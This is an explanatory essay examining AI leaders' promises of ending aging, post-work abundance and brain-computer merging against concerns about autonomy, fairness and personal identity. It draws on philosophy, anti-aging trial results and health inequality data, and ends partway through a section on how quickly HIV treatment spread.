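# Large benefits proposed as goals for advanced AI and their conflicts with autonomy, fairness and identity

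## Which benefits are proposed, and what could they conflict with?

Several leaders of large AI companies, and some philosophers and inventors, have written about what they want advanced AI to achieve. Three goals recur: ending aging, creating enough wealth for everyone to live well without having to work, and joining human minds with machines. Most of these writers think the goals require superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, or something close to it. Hardly anyone objects to health or prosperity as such, but there are disputes about whether people would lose control over their own lives, whether the gains and burdens would be shared unfairly, and whether people would change so deeply that it is doubtful they would still be the same people.

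Suppose that AI-run laboratories develop a treatment that stops aging, a yearly infusion that keeps the body at a biological age of thirty. Even if the infusion works, it could go wrong in three ways. To save money on pensions and hospitals, a government might make it compulsory, even for a woman who has decided that eighty-five years is a full life. It could instead be voluntary but cost more per course than most people earn in a decade, so that company owners stay thirty for centuries while their cleaners grow old and die. Or it could be free and voluntary but renew brain tissue along with everything else, and after two hundred years the patient might have none of the memories, attachments or plans of the woman who first walked into the clinic. Somebody would be alive and healthy, but it is unclear whether the woman who began the treatment would have benefited.

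Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Making an infusion free does not help a woman who never wanted it. People who could not have paid for the infusion also gain little from a right to refuse it.

### The promises

The most detailed promises come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, directs laboratory equipment and people, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

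Amodei's central estimate is that advanced AI would produce in five to ten years the progress in biology that would otherwise take human researchers fifty to a hundred. By his count, roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR gene editing or genome sequencing, arguably drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another twenty-five years to realize that it could edit genes. If a shortage of talent is what limits discovery, millions of talented AI systems that design and run experiments should speed it up at least tenfold. Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold speedup because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to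 wait for the results of others.

He uses that rate to list results, though he admits he followed no rigorous method. The list includes preventing and treating nearly all natural infectious disease, possibly reducing cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years.

The last item, a doubled human lifespan, has the thinnest support. Amodei reasons that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would be on trend. But the first increase came mostly from keeping children alive, and the age that the very oldest people reach rose far less. He grants that slowing aging will take different interventions but says he trusts the trend anyway. He also cites drugs that lengthen maximum lifespan in rats by 25 to 50% and some turtles that live 200 years, but these examples don't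 show how to extend human lifespan. He adds that if people live to 150, they might reach "escape velocity", where medicine extends their lives enough for them to live as long as they want, though he doesn't guarantee that biology allows it. He also notes that even if researchers did double the lifespan within his ten years, they might not be able to tell by then.

The essay moves from cures to more ambitious changes. Amodei wants people to control their own weight, appearance and reproduction, which he calls "biological freedom". He thinks most mental illness is curable, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. He then proposes drugs or light stimulation for people who anger quickly or cannot concentrate, and finally more frequent moments of love, beauty and inspiration in people's lives. He does not say where healing ends and redesign begins, and many people who would accept the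 first would hesitate over the second. He leaves out mind uploading, which means copying a brain's structure and activity into a computer so that the mind runs there. He considers it almost certainly possible in principle but unlikely within the ten years he covers.

On wealth, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes more sweeping gains in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He envisions humanoid robots running the supply chain that builds more robots, which then build more chip factories and data centers, while the price of machine intelligence falls towards the price of the electricity it uses. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear along the way, but thinks the world will be getting rich fast enough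 to consider policies it never could before, though he does not specify any.

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, calls one such policy "universal high income", a payment large enough that people can have whatever goods and services the machines produce, with work optional. In a 2025 letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued against a future in which central systems automate all valuable work and everyone else lives on a dole from the output. He would instead give each person a superintelligent assistant to use for their own purposes. Both men promise abundance for all, but they disagree about whether to provide it as money or as a tool, which matters a good deal for how much control the recipients have.

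The third goal is the least developed in the executives' own writing. Altman suggests that scientists might produce a true high-bandwidth brain-computer interface, a device that carries signals between the brain and a computer, and predicts that some people will "plug in". Altman backs Merge Labs and Musk backs Neuralink, both of which work on such devices. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil makes far more definite predictions in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024): human-level AI by 2029, microscopic robots that connect the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and a millionfold expansion of human intelligence by 2045.

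In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tests the promises others make about advanced AI more than he makes his own. He assumes they have all been fulfilled, so that technology can do every task better than people can and people can alter their own minds and moods at will. He then asks what people would do all day, and why.

### Revisions in 2026

Amodei's tone had changed by January 2026, when *The Adolescence of Technology* listed longer lives and altered biology as possible dangers as well as hopes. He wrote that attempts to make people smarter might also make them unstable or power-hungry, and that he finds the risks of uploaded minds "disquieting". He also described people being "puppeted" by an AI that watches everything they do and tells them what to do and say. They would lead good lives by most measures, but without freedom or pride in their achievements.

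Amodei also gives more attention to money in a later 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects that growth may become easy and that the hard part will be letting everyone share in it. He names universal basic income and universal capital accounts as possible ways to do this. He also asks drug regulators to prepare for "surrogate endpoints" in aging, which are measurements used instead of waiting decades to see who lives longer. Without some such substitute, no trial of an anti-aging drug could finish within his timetable.

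Amodei's largest revision is on speed. In January he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and allowed only for a slight moderation if democracies denied chips to their rivals. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He does not want a halt to training, and he thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal and that President Trump rejected it.

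Amodei still proposes these benefits. The September essay opens with them and predicts cures for most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". In 2024 he counted that period from the arrival of powerful AI, but he now appears to count it from the present. The opening summary doesn't mention longer life, though.

### What the authors say about consent, access and staying human

All of these authors would let individuals decide whether and how to use the new technology. Altman expects many people to go on living much as they do now. Amodei worries about people who opt out but rejects coercing them. Zuckerberg's assistant would serve whatever aims its owner has.

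That covers the woman in the clinic, but not the earlier decision about whether to build a world with such clinics, which no individual can opt out of. The income Musk proposes would go to people who never agreed to lose their jobs. Altman writes that society has to decide on "broad bounds" for what users may do, and that the conversation about them should start soon, but the same essay begins by announcing that the takeoff is already under way. Amodei concedes that his vision contains values and political choices that not everyone will share, but suggests that most attempts to imagine a good world end up somewhere near it.

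The authors agree in principle about access but differ in detail. Amodei is the most specific. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and he proposes a target for poor countries to be healthier by then than rich ones are today. He says growth that left the developing world behind would be "a terrible moral failure". For access within rich countries, he relies on markets, which made mobile phones cheap, and on voters to demand the treatments. Altman wants to solve the alignment problem first, which he describes as making sure that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. He then wants to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

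Their answers about staying human are the vaguest. Altman reassures readers that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that "the merge happens slowly". A slow change may well be easier to live through, but Altman does not argue that it would also leave the same person at the end. Kurzweil does argue for this. He holds that a person whose brain is gradually replaced by artificial parts survives the process, since living brains already replace their own material all the time.

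Amodei avoids the hardest version of the identity question by setting uploading aside, but the question returns in his chapter on the mind. He notes that some psychopaths may have had unusual brains from early childhood, and wonders whether medicine could make an adult brain more plastic again and reshape it. A man who agreed to that would be agreeing to lose a character he has always had. The treatment might cure him, or it might replace him with a different person.

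### Older versions of the goals, and their critics

These goals predate AI companies and belong to transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of lifespan, ability and mood. Bostrom's (2005) history of the movement goes back to the Sumerian king Gilgamesh, who finds and then loses a herb of immortality. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher, came closer to Amodei's version. He thought medicine might keep lengthening life without a fixed limit. In 1923 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted clean and abundant energy, control over human genes, and artificial wombs.

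Computers suggested a new way to realize the idea. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Each machine would then design a better one, in what he called an "intelligence explosion", and people would not need to invent anything else. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years.

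Bostrom's history also includes eugenics, the worst precedent for projects of human improvement. In the early twentieth century many governments, with support from progressives as well as racists, tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. American authorities forcibly sterilized some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, and Nazi Germany went on to mass murder. The biologist Julian Huxley, apparently the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957, was a leading figure in Britain's Eugenics Society. He wrote of humanity transcending itself as a whole, with "man remaining man". His brother Aldous had already imagined how that might turn out in *Brave New World* (1932), where the rulers breed people for their caste and keep them content with conditioning and a drug.

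Later transhumanists responded to this history by making individual choice part of their program. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) asks that the technology be available to "those who wish to use" it, and ideally that everybody have the chance, for reasons including fairness and political support. On identity, he argues that a person can survive additions, such as more years, memory or intelligence, more easily than subtractions, such as brain damage, so long as most of what matters to her carries over. But some ways of being may differ so much from ours that nobody now alive could adopt them and still exist. He thinks a person might accept even that loss if enough of what she values continued without her.

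Bostrom, himself an advocate, had already raised the three worries about the infusion in an essay twenty years ago. He also argued that wide access is, other things being equal, a reason to move as fast as possible, which is in tension with this year's calls for restraint. His one non-negotiable condition was avoiding a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently cripples its future.

Three groups dispute the transhumanist case, and they dispute different parts of it.

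Liberal egalitarians, such as the American philosophers Norman Daniels and Allen Buchanan, do not object to technology that improves people, but they ask who can afford it, what happens to those who cannot, and whether institutions still treat everyone as equals afterwards.

Bioconservatives think people should refuse some changes even if everyone could have them, because those changes damage something valuable in human nature or human relations. The American physician and ethicist Leon Kass has argued that mortality gives human lives their seriousness. When the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked in 2004 for the world's most dangerous idea, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, because he thinks equal rights rest on a nature that all humans share. Amodei hopes to see Fukuyama's old forecast of a triumph for liberal democracy come true, but he proposes to get there with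 technologies that Fukuyama regards as a threat to liberal democracy's foundations.

Critics of the technology industry, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, point to who is making these promises and argue that the goals serve a narrow group. Amodei partly agrees, writing that talk of radical futures often reads like the fantasy of a small subculture and that an AI company praising the benefits of AI can sound like propaganda. He and Altman both sell AI, which is a good reason to check their forecasts carefully, but it does not show that a cure for Alzheimer's would be worth less to someone who has it.

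The groups overlap. It is consistent for one person to welcome longer lives, distrust the companies and insist on public funding.

### Autonomy, distributive justice and personal identity

These disputes turn on three values that need exact definitions.

Autonomy is a person's ability and right to direct their own life by their own values. One can be harmed without the other. A law that forces the infusion on an unwilling woman violates her right without impairing her judgment. Amodei's puppeted user signed up freely and could perhaps cancel tomorrow, but after years of taking instructions he may be out of practice at making his own decisions.

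Distributive justice concerns who should receive which benefits and bear which burdens. Philosophers disagree widely about its principles, even in simple cases. Suppose a clinic has one course of treatment left. It would give ten more years to Anna, who will otherwise die at 90, or eight more years to Ben, who will otherwise die at 50.

- Utilitarians want the largest total benefit, so if every year is equally good they treat Anna.
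- Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so Ben's eight years probably outweigh Anna's ten.
- Sufficientarians care that everyone has enough, so if 75 years count as enough they treat Ben, and they have much less to say about people who are already past that age.
- Rawlsians, who follow the American philosopher John Rawls, judge a society's basic institutions more than single doses, and once equal liberties and fair opportunities are in place they accept only those inequalities that most benefit the worst-off group.
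- Libertarians ask whether the clinic came by the drug, and the buyer by the money, through just acquisition and free exchange, and if so they accept whatever sale the two agree on.

The choice of principle strongly affects how a benefit is judged. Given the same facts, a utilitarian could consider a program that adds thirty years to already long lives a great success, while a sufficientarian could consider it a low priority.

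Personal identity is what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. A man of seventy is the same person as the boy he was at seven, though he differs from that boy in nearly every respect. Some philosophers explain this through the continuing life of a body or brain. Others explain it through psychological connectedness, the direct links of memory, intention and character between a person at two times, which come in degrees. These accounts lead to different conclusions about the patient who has taken the infusion for two hundred years. Her body has been alive throughout, so on the first account she is still here. She has few or no direct links to the woman who took the first dose, so anyone who cares mainly about those links should say that little of what mattered to that woman has survived.

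Embryo screening, which Amodei expects to prevent most genetic disease, raises a related question about who benefits. Parents select a different embryo rather than heal an affected one, so a healthy child is born but no sick child recovers. People who think a benefit must benefit somebody will find it harder to count screening as a gain than to count a cure as one, even if both reduce disease rates equally.

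### Conflicts of means and conflicts built into the goal

Some conflicts with autonomy, fairness and identity come from how people pursue a benefit, and others come from the benefit itself. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the technology is safe, free, voluntary and available everywhere, and ask whether the conflict remains. If it does, it comes from the benefit itself. Conflicts over compulsory or unaffordable infusions would disappear, and better laws, subsidies or engineering could in principle remove them.

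The memory loss may or may not be avoidable. If the infusion erases memories because the first version is crude, a gentler version solves the problem. But if a person wants to become a radically different kind of being, no improvement in technique will give her both the complete transformation and the assurance that she will still exist to enjoy it, because the change itself is what she wants.

The puppeted life, in which a person follows a machine's advice about what to do, is a clearer case of a goal that itself conflicts with autonomy. Amodei imagines it arising through ordinary business and "nominally consensual transactions", so people would already have consented, at least formally. Improving the advice would only make it more tempting to follow. If the benefit is a machine that always knows what a person should do next, that person gets more of the benefit by deciding less.

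Conflicts with fairness also depend on the kind of benefit. A cure for cancer is worth just as much to a patient if her neighbor gets it too, so wide access would remove most of the unfairness. But some enhancements are positional goods, whose value to a person depends on having more of them than other people do. If an applicant takes a drug to beat the other applicants, she loses that advantage once they all take it, although everyone may still benefit if the drug also makes them better at the job.

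Whether the danger of income without work lies in the goal itself or in how it is reached depends on how the goal is stated. Amodei warned in January that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, and that people who lose that leverage may lose their say in government. If the goal is a high income for everyone, ownership and voting rules might protect the recipients, so the danger lies in how the goal is reached. But if the goal is a world that no longer needs anyone's labor, achieving it also removes people's leverage.

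The test makes the proposals look better than they are because it assumes the best possible delivery, which nobody ever gets. Amodei himself expects that people who are behind will not fully catch up in the first years. For someone who dies during a shortage, the harm is permanent even if policy could have fixed the shortage. A conflict of means can therefore do more damage in practice than a conflict in the goal.

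Speed is also a means, because longer life does not require a century of medical progress to arrive in a decade. Amodei said in 2024 that his timetable was probably close to the limit of what a society can absorb without extreme turbulence. The slower pace he now asks for is meant to allow time for safety work. If governments used that time to plan trials, prices and laws, it could ease several conflicts of means. A conflict in the goal would remain after the extra year or two, though people would have had longer to decide whether they wanted the goal.

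## Would a life of centuries be good for the person who lives it?

Even a safe, free and voluntary infusion would not benefit the person who received it if the centuries of healthy life it gave her were bad for her. Some philosophers think she would run out of reasons to live, and others think she would change so much that the later centuries would hardly be hers. The strength of these worries depends partly on how long she would live.

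### What ending aging would mean

People who did not age would still die, but their risk of death would stay low instead of doubling about every eight years, as it does for adults now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that medicine could hold everyone at the risk of a healthy person aged 20 to 25 in a developed country. That risk is 0.05 to 0.08% a year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At a constant 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

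Lifespans would vary widely around the average. About 7% of these people would die in their first hundred years without aging, half would die within about 990 years, and a quarter would live for more than 2,000.

Bostrom calls the figure conservative, since superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. But the calculation also assumes that medicine would repair whatever goes wrong in a human brain after two hundred years, and nobody knows what that would be. The 150-year lifespan that Amodei predicts would require only slower aging, and some of the arguments below hardly apply to a life of that length.

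### Where the science stands in late 2026

Nobody has yet shown that a treatment slows aging in humans, let alone stops it. The current trials have much smaller aims.

One trial tests partial reprogramming, which switches on a few genes to push an old cell back towards a younger state. Four such genes can turn an adult cell into something like a stem cell, but a nerve cell taken that far back would stop working as a nerve cell. In the trial, Life Biosciences, a Boston company, uses three of the four and tries to stop well short of that point. A virus carries the genes into the neurons that connect the eye to the brain, and the genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off. Harvard researchers reversed vision loss in mice with the same three genes in 2020, according to Scientific American's *World-first*, a report on the first human patient.

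In October, Life Biosciences (2026) released results for three people with glaucoma, 56 days into treatment. None had a serious side effect, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two of the three did better on a standard test of how well they detect light across their field of vision. The safety result is encouraging, but three people is a very small sample. The vision result is much weaker, because the trial has no control group and patients often improve on this test with practice. The trial plans to enroll only 18 participants, according to a copy of its registry entry, *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*.

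Complete success would restore some people's sight. The company's chief scientific officer told Scientific American that it is not currently attempting whole-body rejuvenation. Reprogramming might make some cells cancerous. This risk is one reason to start with the eye, where side effects are less likely to kill the patient, and a reason to doubt that doctors will soon try reprogramming every organ at once.

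AI has played a larger part in developing rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company's paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to naming a candidate drug. In a later trial in China, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to the review *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Another review, *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, reports that lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters in the group on 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group. This result is promising, but each group had fewer than twenty patients, so a larger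 trial is needed.

In September 2026 Insilico published a second analysis of the same trial, this one on aging. It used proteomic aging clocks, which *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes as models that estimate a person's biological age from large amounts of protein data. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, 42 of the 71 patients let researchers measure 2,841 proteins in their blood, and the team applied six clocks built by different groups. All six pointed towards a younger biological age. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, finds the agreement interesting because clocks often disagree, but adds that the drug may only make patients' proteins look younger as their lungs improve. The trial can't rule this out because every patient had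 the disease, so giving the drug to healthy older people would be a better test.

Amodei's timetable depends on surrogate endpoints, and these clocks are the obvious candidates, so it matters a great deal whether they work. Even Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for anti-aging treatments, concedes in *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* that any clock might overstate or understate a treatment's effect, and that nobody can know which in advance. The direct way to find out is to follow treated people until they die, which takes the decades the clock was supposed to save.

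A few trials target aging itself. One in the ISRCTN trial registry lists "Ageing" as the health condition. Its researchers give healthy older volunteers one of three drugs for three weeks and count senescent cells, which have stopped dividing, in samples of their fat. The trial has no placebo group. Felipe Sierra, who formerly directed aging biology research at the US National Institute on Aging, complains in Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment* (2026) that promising science is not getting proper human tests while "snake oil people" promise far too much.

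Human trials so far give little support to Amodei's forecast. None of the evidence here refutes it, though, since the forecast depends on AI that can do far more than design one lung drug.

### Running out of reasons to live

The philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known argument against endless life in "The Makropulos Case", a 1973 essay. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, a singer whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three hundred years. She is healthy, but everything bores her and she no longer cares about anyone. She refuses another dose and dies.

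Williams thought death usually harms people because they have what he called categorical desires, which do not depend on the assumption that they will be alive anyway. Most people want to avoid toothache for as long as they live, but that desire gives them no reason to go on living. A woman who wants to finish a novel or see her daughter grow up does have such a reason, and death would prevent what she wants.

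He then argued that these desires cannot sustain a person forever. If Elina keeps the same character, only a limited range of things can matter to her, and after enough time they will all have happened to her and she will be bored. If her character changes and she acquires new desires, she may avoid boredom, but the person who enjoys the new life will want things that the earlier Elina did not want and might even have despised. Williams thought an endless life could appeal to someone only if she would really be the one living it and if that life were suitably related to the aims that make her want to survive. A change of character puts the second condition at risk.

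The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He agreed that some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again. But other pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable as long as they do not come too often. A person who would soon be sick of her favorite dish if she ate it every day might enjoy it indefinitely once a month. Fischer also thought Williams set too high a standard, since ordinary lives contain plenty of boredom and people do not usually conclude that they would be better off dead.

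A defender of Williams can answer that enjoying dinner is different from living for it. Elina might still like good meals but have no reason to want another century of them. This reply is more convincing for food than for music or religion, which some people do live for.

In "Immortality without Boredom" (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa challenged the psychology behind the claim that an endless life would become boring. They distinguished boredom with a particular situation, which repetition can cause, from a lasting inability to take an interest in anything. Elina suffers from the lasting kind, and they argued that psychological research does not show that having done everything already causes it. If they are right, she needs treatment more than new experiences. The evidence is limited, though, because nobody on record has lived past 122.

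On character, Fischer answers that people already accept great changes within a normal life. A girl who cares only about dancing may become a contented judge at sixty, and we don't usually doubt that surviving was good for her. It matters that she changed through her own experiences and choices. That seems right over forty years, but four hundred years of such changes could make her someone she would never have agreed to become, even if she was content with each change.

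Williams was writing about eternity, so his argument matters less for a life of centuries. If categorical desires ran out after 3,000 years, most people with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would never reach that point. Someone who takes a yearly infusion can also stop, as Elina did. As long as stopping remains an option, possible boredom in 2400 is a weak reason to refuse a dose in 2040.

### Whether a life needs an end

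Kass thinks mortality improves a life even if boredom never sets in. In his 2001 essay "L'Chaim and Its Limits", he argued that people take their lives seriously and get things done because they know their time is short. He asked whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing a quarter more games. He also thought that people love beautiful things partly because they fade, and that courage requires a life one can lose. Homer's immortal gods look frivolous next to his heroes. Kass suspected that people who long for immortality really want something else, such as wisdom or wholeness, which extra years would not give them.

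The point about courage applies only to beings who cannot die. A firefighter with 1,400 expected years could still die in a burning house, and she would lose far more than a firefighter does today. Kass might reply that people with so much to lose would become timid, and they might. If accidents caused most deaths, a cautious person might avoid mountains and motorcycles for a thousand years. But that timidity would come from the remaining risk of death.

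His point about deadlines also seems too strong. People usually finish their work because an employer is waiting, a rival may get there first or they want to move on to something else, and few finish because they expect to die. Some chances would still pass in a much longer life, since a child is four only once and friends drift apart. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a more careful version of the worry in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), arguing that much of what we value depends on time being scarce, so that we have to choose one thing over another. That is a serious objection to an endless life, but time would still be scarce, though less so, in a life that averages 1,400 years.

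Kass's argument also gives no reason to think that the present lifespan is the right one. If eighty years are better than eight hundred because limited time makes people take life seriously, forty might be better still. Defenders of long life sometimes add the weak reply that the last century's gains in life expectancy did not make people less serious. It is weak because adults who reached old age a century ago had expected to live to much the same age as adults expect to now.

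In *Setting Limits* (1987), the American bioethicist Daniel Callahan argued that by their late seventies or early eighties most people have had the chance to work, love and raise a family, so death is then sad but acceptable. Bostrom rejects a stricter view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer is hardly a benefit. He thinks this view seems plausible because old age now brings illness, pain, loneliness and poor prospects. A healthy person of seventy with friends, youthful energy and an interesting future, he argues, would have as much reason to go on living as anyone else.

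Bostrom supports this with a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to keep that time, and patients still alive a year later would trade away even less. These patients evidently did not regard their lives as full. However, the question was about months, so it gives little guidance on whether a seven-hundredth year would be worth having. Bostrom's reply also does not answer Williams's argument, because Elina's health is perfect.

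### How much a distant self matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness, which depends on direct links such as memories, plans and traits, from psychological continuity, which requires only overlapping chains of these links. A woman of 300 may remember being 250, and at 250 she may have remembered being 200. The chain can reach back to her at 30 even if she has no memory, plan or trait left from that age. Continuity with her younger self could therefore last for thousands of years, even after all connectedness to it was gone.

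Parfit thought connectedness was the more important of the two, and that it can be rational to care less about a future self when fewer links remain. He discussed a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer fifty years later. The boy treats his older self almost as another person. Parfit thought we should criticize him as we criticize people who harm others, and not only for neglecting his own interests.

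Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, applied a related idea to death in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). On his account, a person's identity depends on her brain remaining able to produce consciousness, but her present stake in a future benefit also depends on the strength of the psychological and physical ties between her now and her later self. He called this stake a time-relative interest. It explains why many people think the death of a twenty-year-old is worse than the death of a newborn, who loses more years but has hardly any ties to the adult it would become. By the same reasoning, a year in the distant future counts for less to the woman deciding whether to start the infusion, even though she would be the one living it.

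A worked example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that 98% of a person's connections survive each year, that every year is equally good, and that her concern for a future year falls in step with the connections. This year counts as 1, next year as 0.98, the year after as 0.98 × 0.98, and so on. The total for T years is

(1 − 0.98^T) / 0.02.

Forty years then count as about 28 weighted years. An endless life counts as no more than 50, because the later years have too little weight to add much. Judged from the present, living forever is less than twice as good for her as living for forty years.

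The 98% survival rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. The table shows the totals at other rates, leaving aside the risk of dying.

| Connections surviving each year | 40 years count as | 100 years count as | 1,400 years count as | An endless life counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 98% | 28 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| 99% | 33 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 39 | 95 | 754 | 1,000 |

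The result also depends on the assumption that every connection eventually disappears. If a tenth of them lasted permanently, perhaps a temperament or a few deep attachments, and the rest faded at 2% a year, 1,400 years would count as about 185 instead of 50.

The 98% calculation is equivalent to a 2% yearly discount rate. Bostrom uses rates of 1.5% and 3% in his model of when to launch superintelligence, but his rates represent simple impatience, where people care less about something because it is later. Parfit's reason for discounting is instead that people change over time, so a person who changed very little would have little reason to discount.

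Many philosophers reject the step from weaker connections to weaker concern. Williams had raised an objection in "The Self and the Future" (1970). Suppose someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that you will first lose all your memories and your character. Most people would still be terrified. If their fear is reasonable, concern for one's future does not depend on psychological connections. David Brink accepts that psychology matters but argues that the important relation is continuity, and on that view the year 2700 need not count for less than next year. Christine Korsgaard argues that a person must treat her future as her own in order to act at all, because carrying out a plan commits her to the later self who will finish it.

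Williams's torture case seems to be strong evidence about fear, but it applies less clearly to hope. A person may dread her distant self's pain and still feel little excitement about that self's career, as if it were a stranger's. Parfit could also call the fear a natural habit that reflection ought to weaken.

Even if the discounting is correct, it does not show that the woman will ever have had enough. At 500 she will be closely connected to herself at 501, and her next forty years will again count as 28. Her death then would be about as bad for her as death at 30 would have been. The argument reduces only the reason she has now to care whether she lives for 200 years or 1,000.

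It also suggests a trade-off for anyone designing the treatment. A drug that preserved memory and character would keep her connected to her past, but might bring on the boredom that Williams described. Forgetting would let her read her favorite novel as if for the first time, but she would lose some of the links that made the long life hers.

### What people say they want

People's answers vary widely with how long the life would be and what condition they would be in. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed aging and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said yes and 56% said no, although 68% thought most other people would accept. The median lifespan respondents considered ideal was 90 years.

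In the same year Nick Dragojlovic published a survey of 1,231 Canadian adults in which 59% wanted to live to 120 if scientific advances made it possible. National differences may explain part of the gap between this result and Pew's, but so may the wording, since Pew asked people to picture themselves having medical treatment. Yael Donner and colleagues (2016) surveyed Americans and found much more interest in living to 120 or beyond if good physical and mental health were guaranteed. This fits Bostrom's suspicion that people who reject a much longer life are often rejecting extra years of old age.

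Fear of poor health does not explain all the reluctance to live longer. Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey (2021) asked 911 American adults about a treatment that would let them live forever without growing older. About 33% would take it, 42% would not and 25% were unsure. Among the 593 respondents aged 18 to 29, 34% said yes and 40% said no. Among the 46 oldest, whose average age was 88, 24% said yes and 59% said no, but that group is too small to support a firm conclusion. Living forever also raises Williams's worry more directly than living to 120 or 150 does.

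These answers are weak evidence about whether a long life would be good for the person living it. Respondents had to imagine something nobody has experienced, and some may have rejected the treatment out of concern for other people. In Pew's survey, about two-thirds agreed that longer lives would strain natural resources, and about as many expected that only wealthy people would have access to the treatment.

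## Who would get the extra years, and who would bear the cost?

Pew's respondents had reason to worry about access, since the wealthy already live longer than the poor. If a treatment for aging added centuries, people who could not get it would fall much further behind, and people not yet born might find the world's land, jobs and offices already taken.

### Today's gaps

Global life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2023, including 62.8 in good health, according to World Health Organization (WHO) estimates reported in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Life expectancy varies widely by country and income. United Nations estimates for the same year put it at about 85 in Japan and about 54 in Nigeria. Raj Chetty and colleagues (2016) matched American tax records with death records for 2001 to 2014 and found that at age 40 the richest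 1% of men could expect to live 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%. For women the gap was 10.1 years.

Medical care probably explains only part of the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor Americans. Poor people lived longest in places where fewer of them smoked, and access to care made little measurable difference. A treatment for aging would be different, because people could buy the extra years directly. If only people in Japan had the treatment, and it raised their life expectancy to Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, the gap with Nigeria would grow from about 30 years to more than 1,300.

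The treatment would be very useful in poor countries, where chronic illnesses, many of which become more common with age, cause a growing share of deaths. In 2023, communicable diseases caused less than half of deaths in low-income countries for the first time, according to Nairametrics' *Global life expectancy rebounds near pre-COVID-19 level at 73.3 years* (2026).

### How fast earlier treatments spread

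Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, objects in his notes on Amodei's essay that much of the world still lacks the medicine that already exists. Three recent treatments give some idea of how long the wait can be.

Doctors began using effective combinations of HIV drugs in 1996, when a year's supply cost more than $10,000. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic combination for $350 a year. But at the end of 2006, when AIDS was killing roughly 2 million people a year, the WHO counted only about 2 million people on treatment in low- and middle-income countries, or 28% of those who needed it. Foreign aid then paid for a large expansion of treatment. By 2024, according to the UN's AIDS program, 77% of all people with HIV were on treatment, and a year of generic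 drugs cost less than $45.

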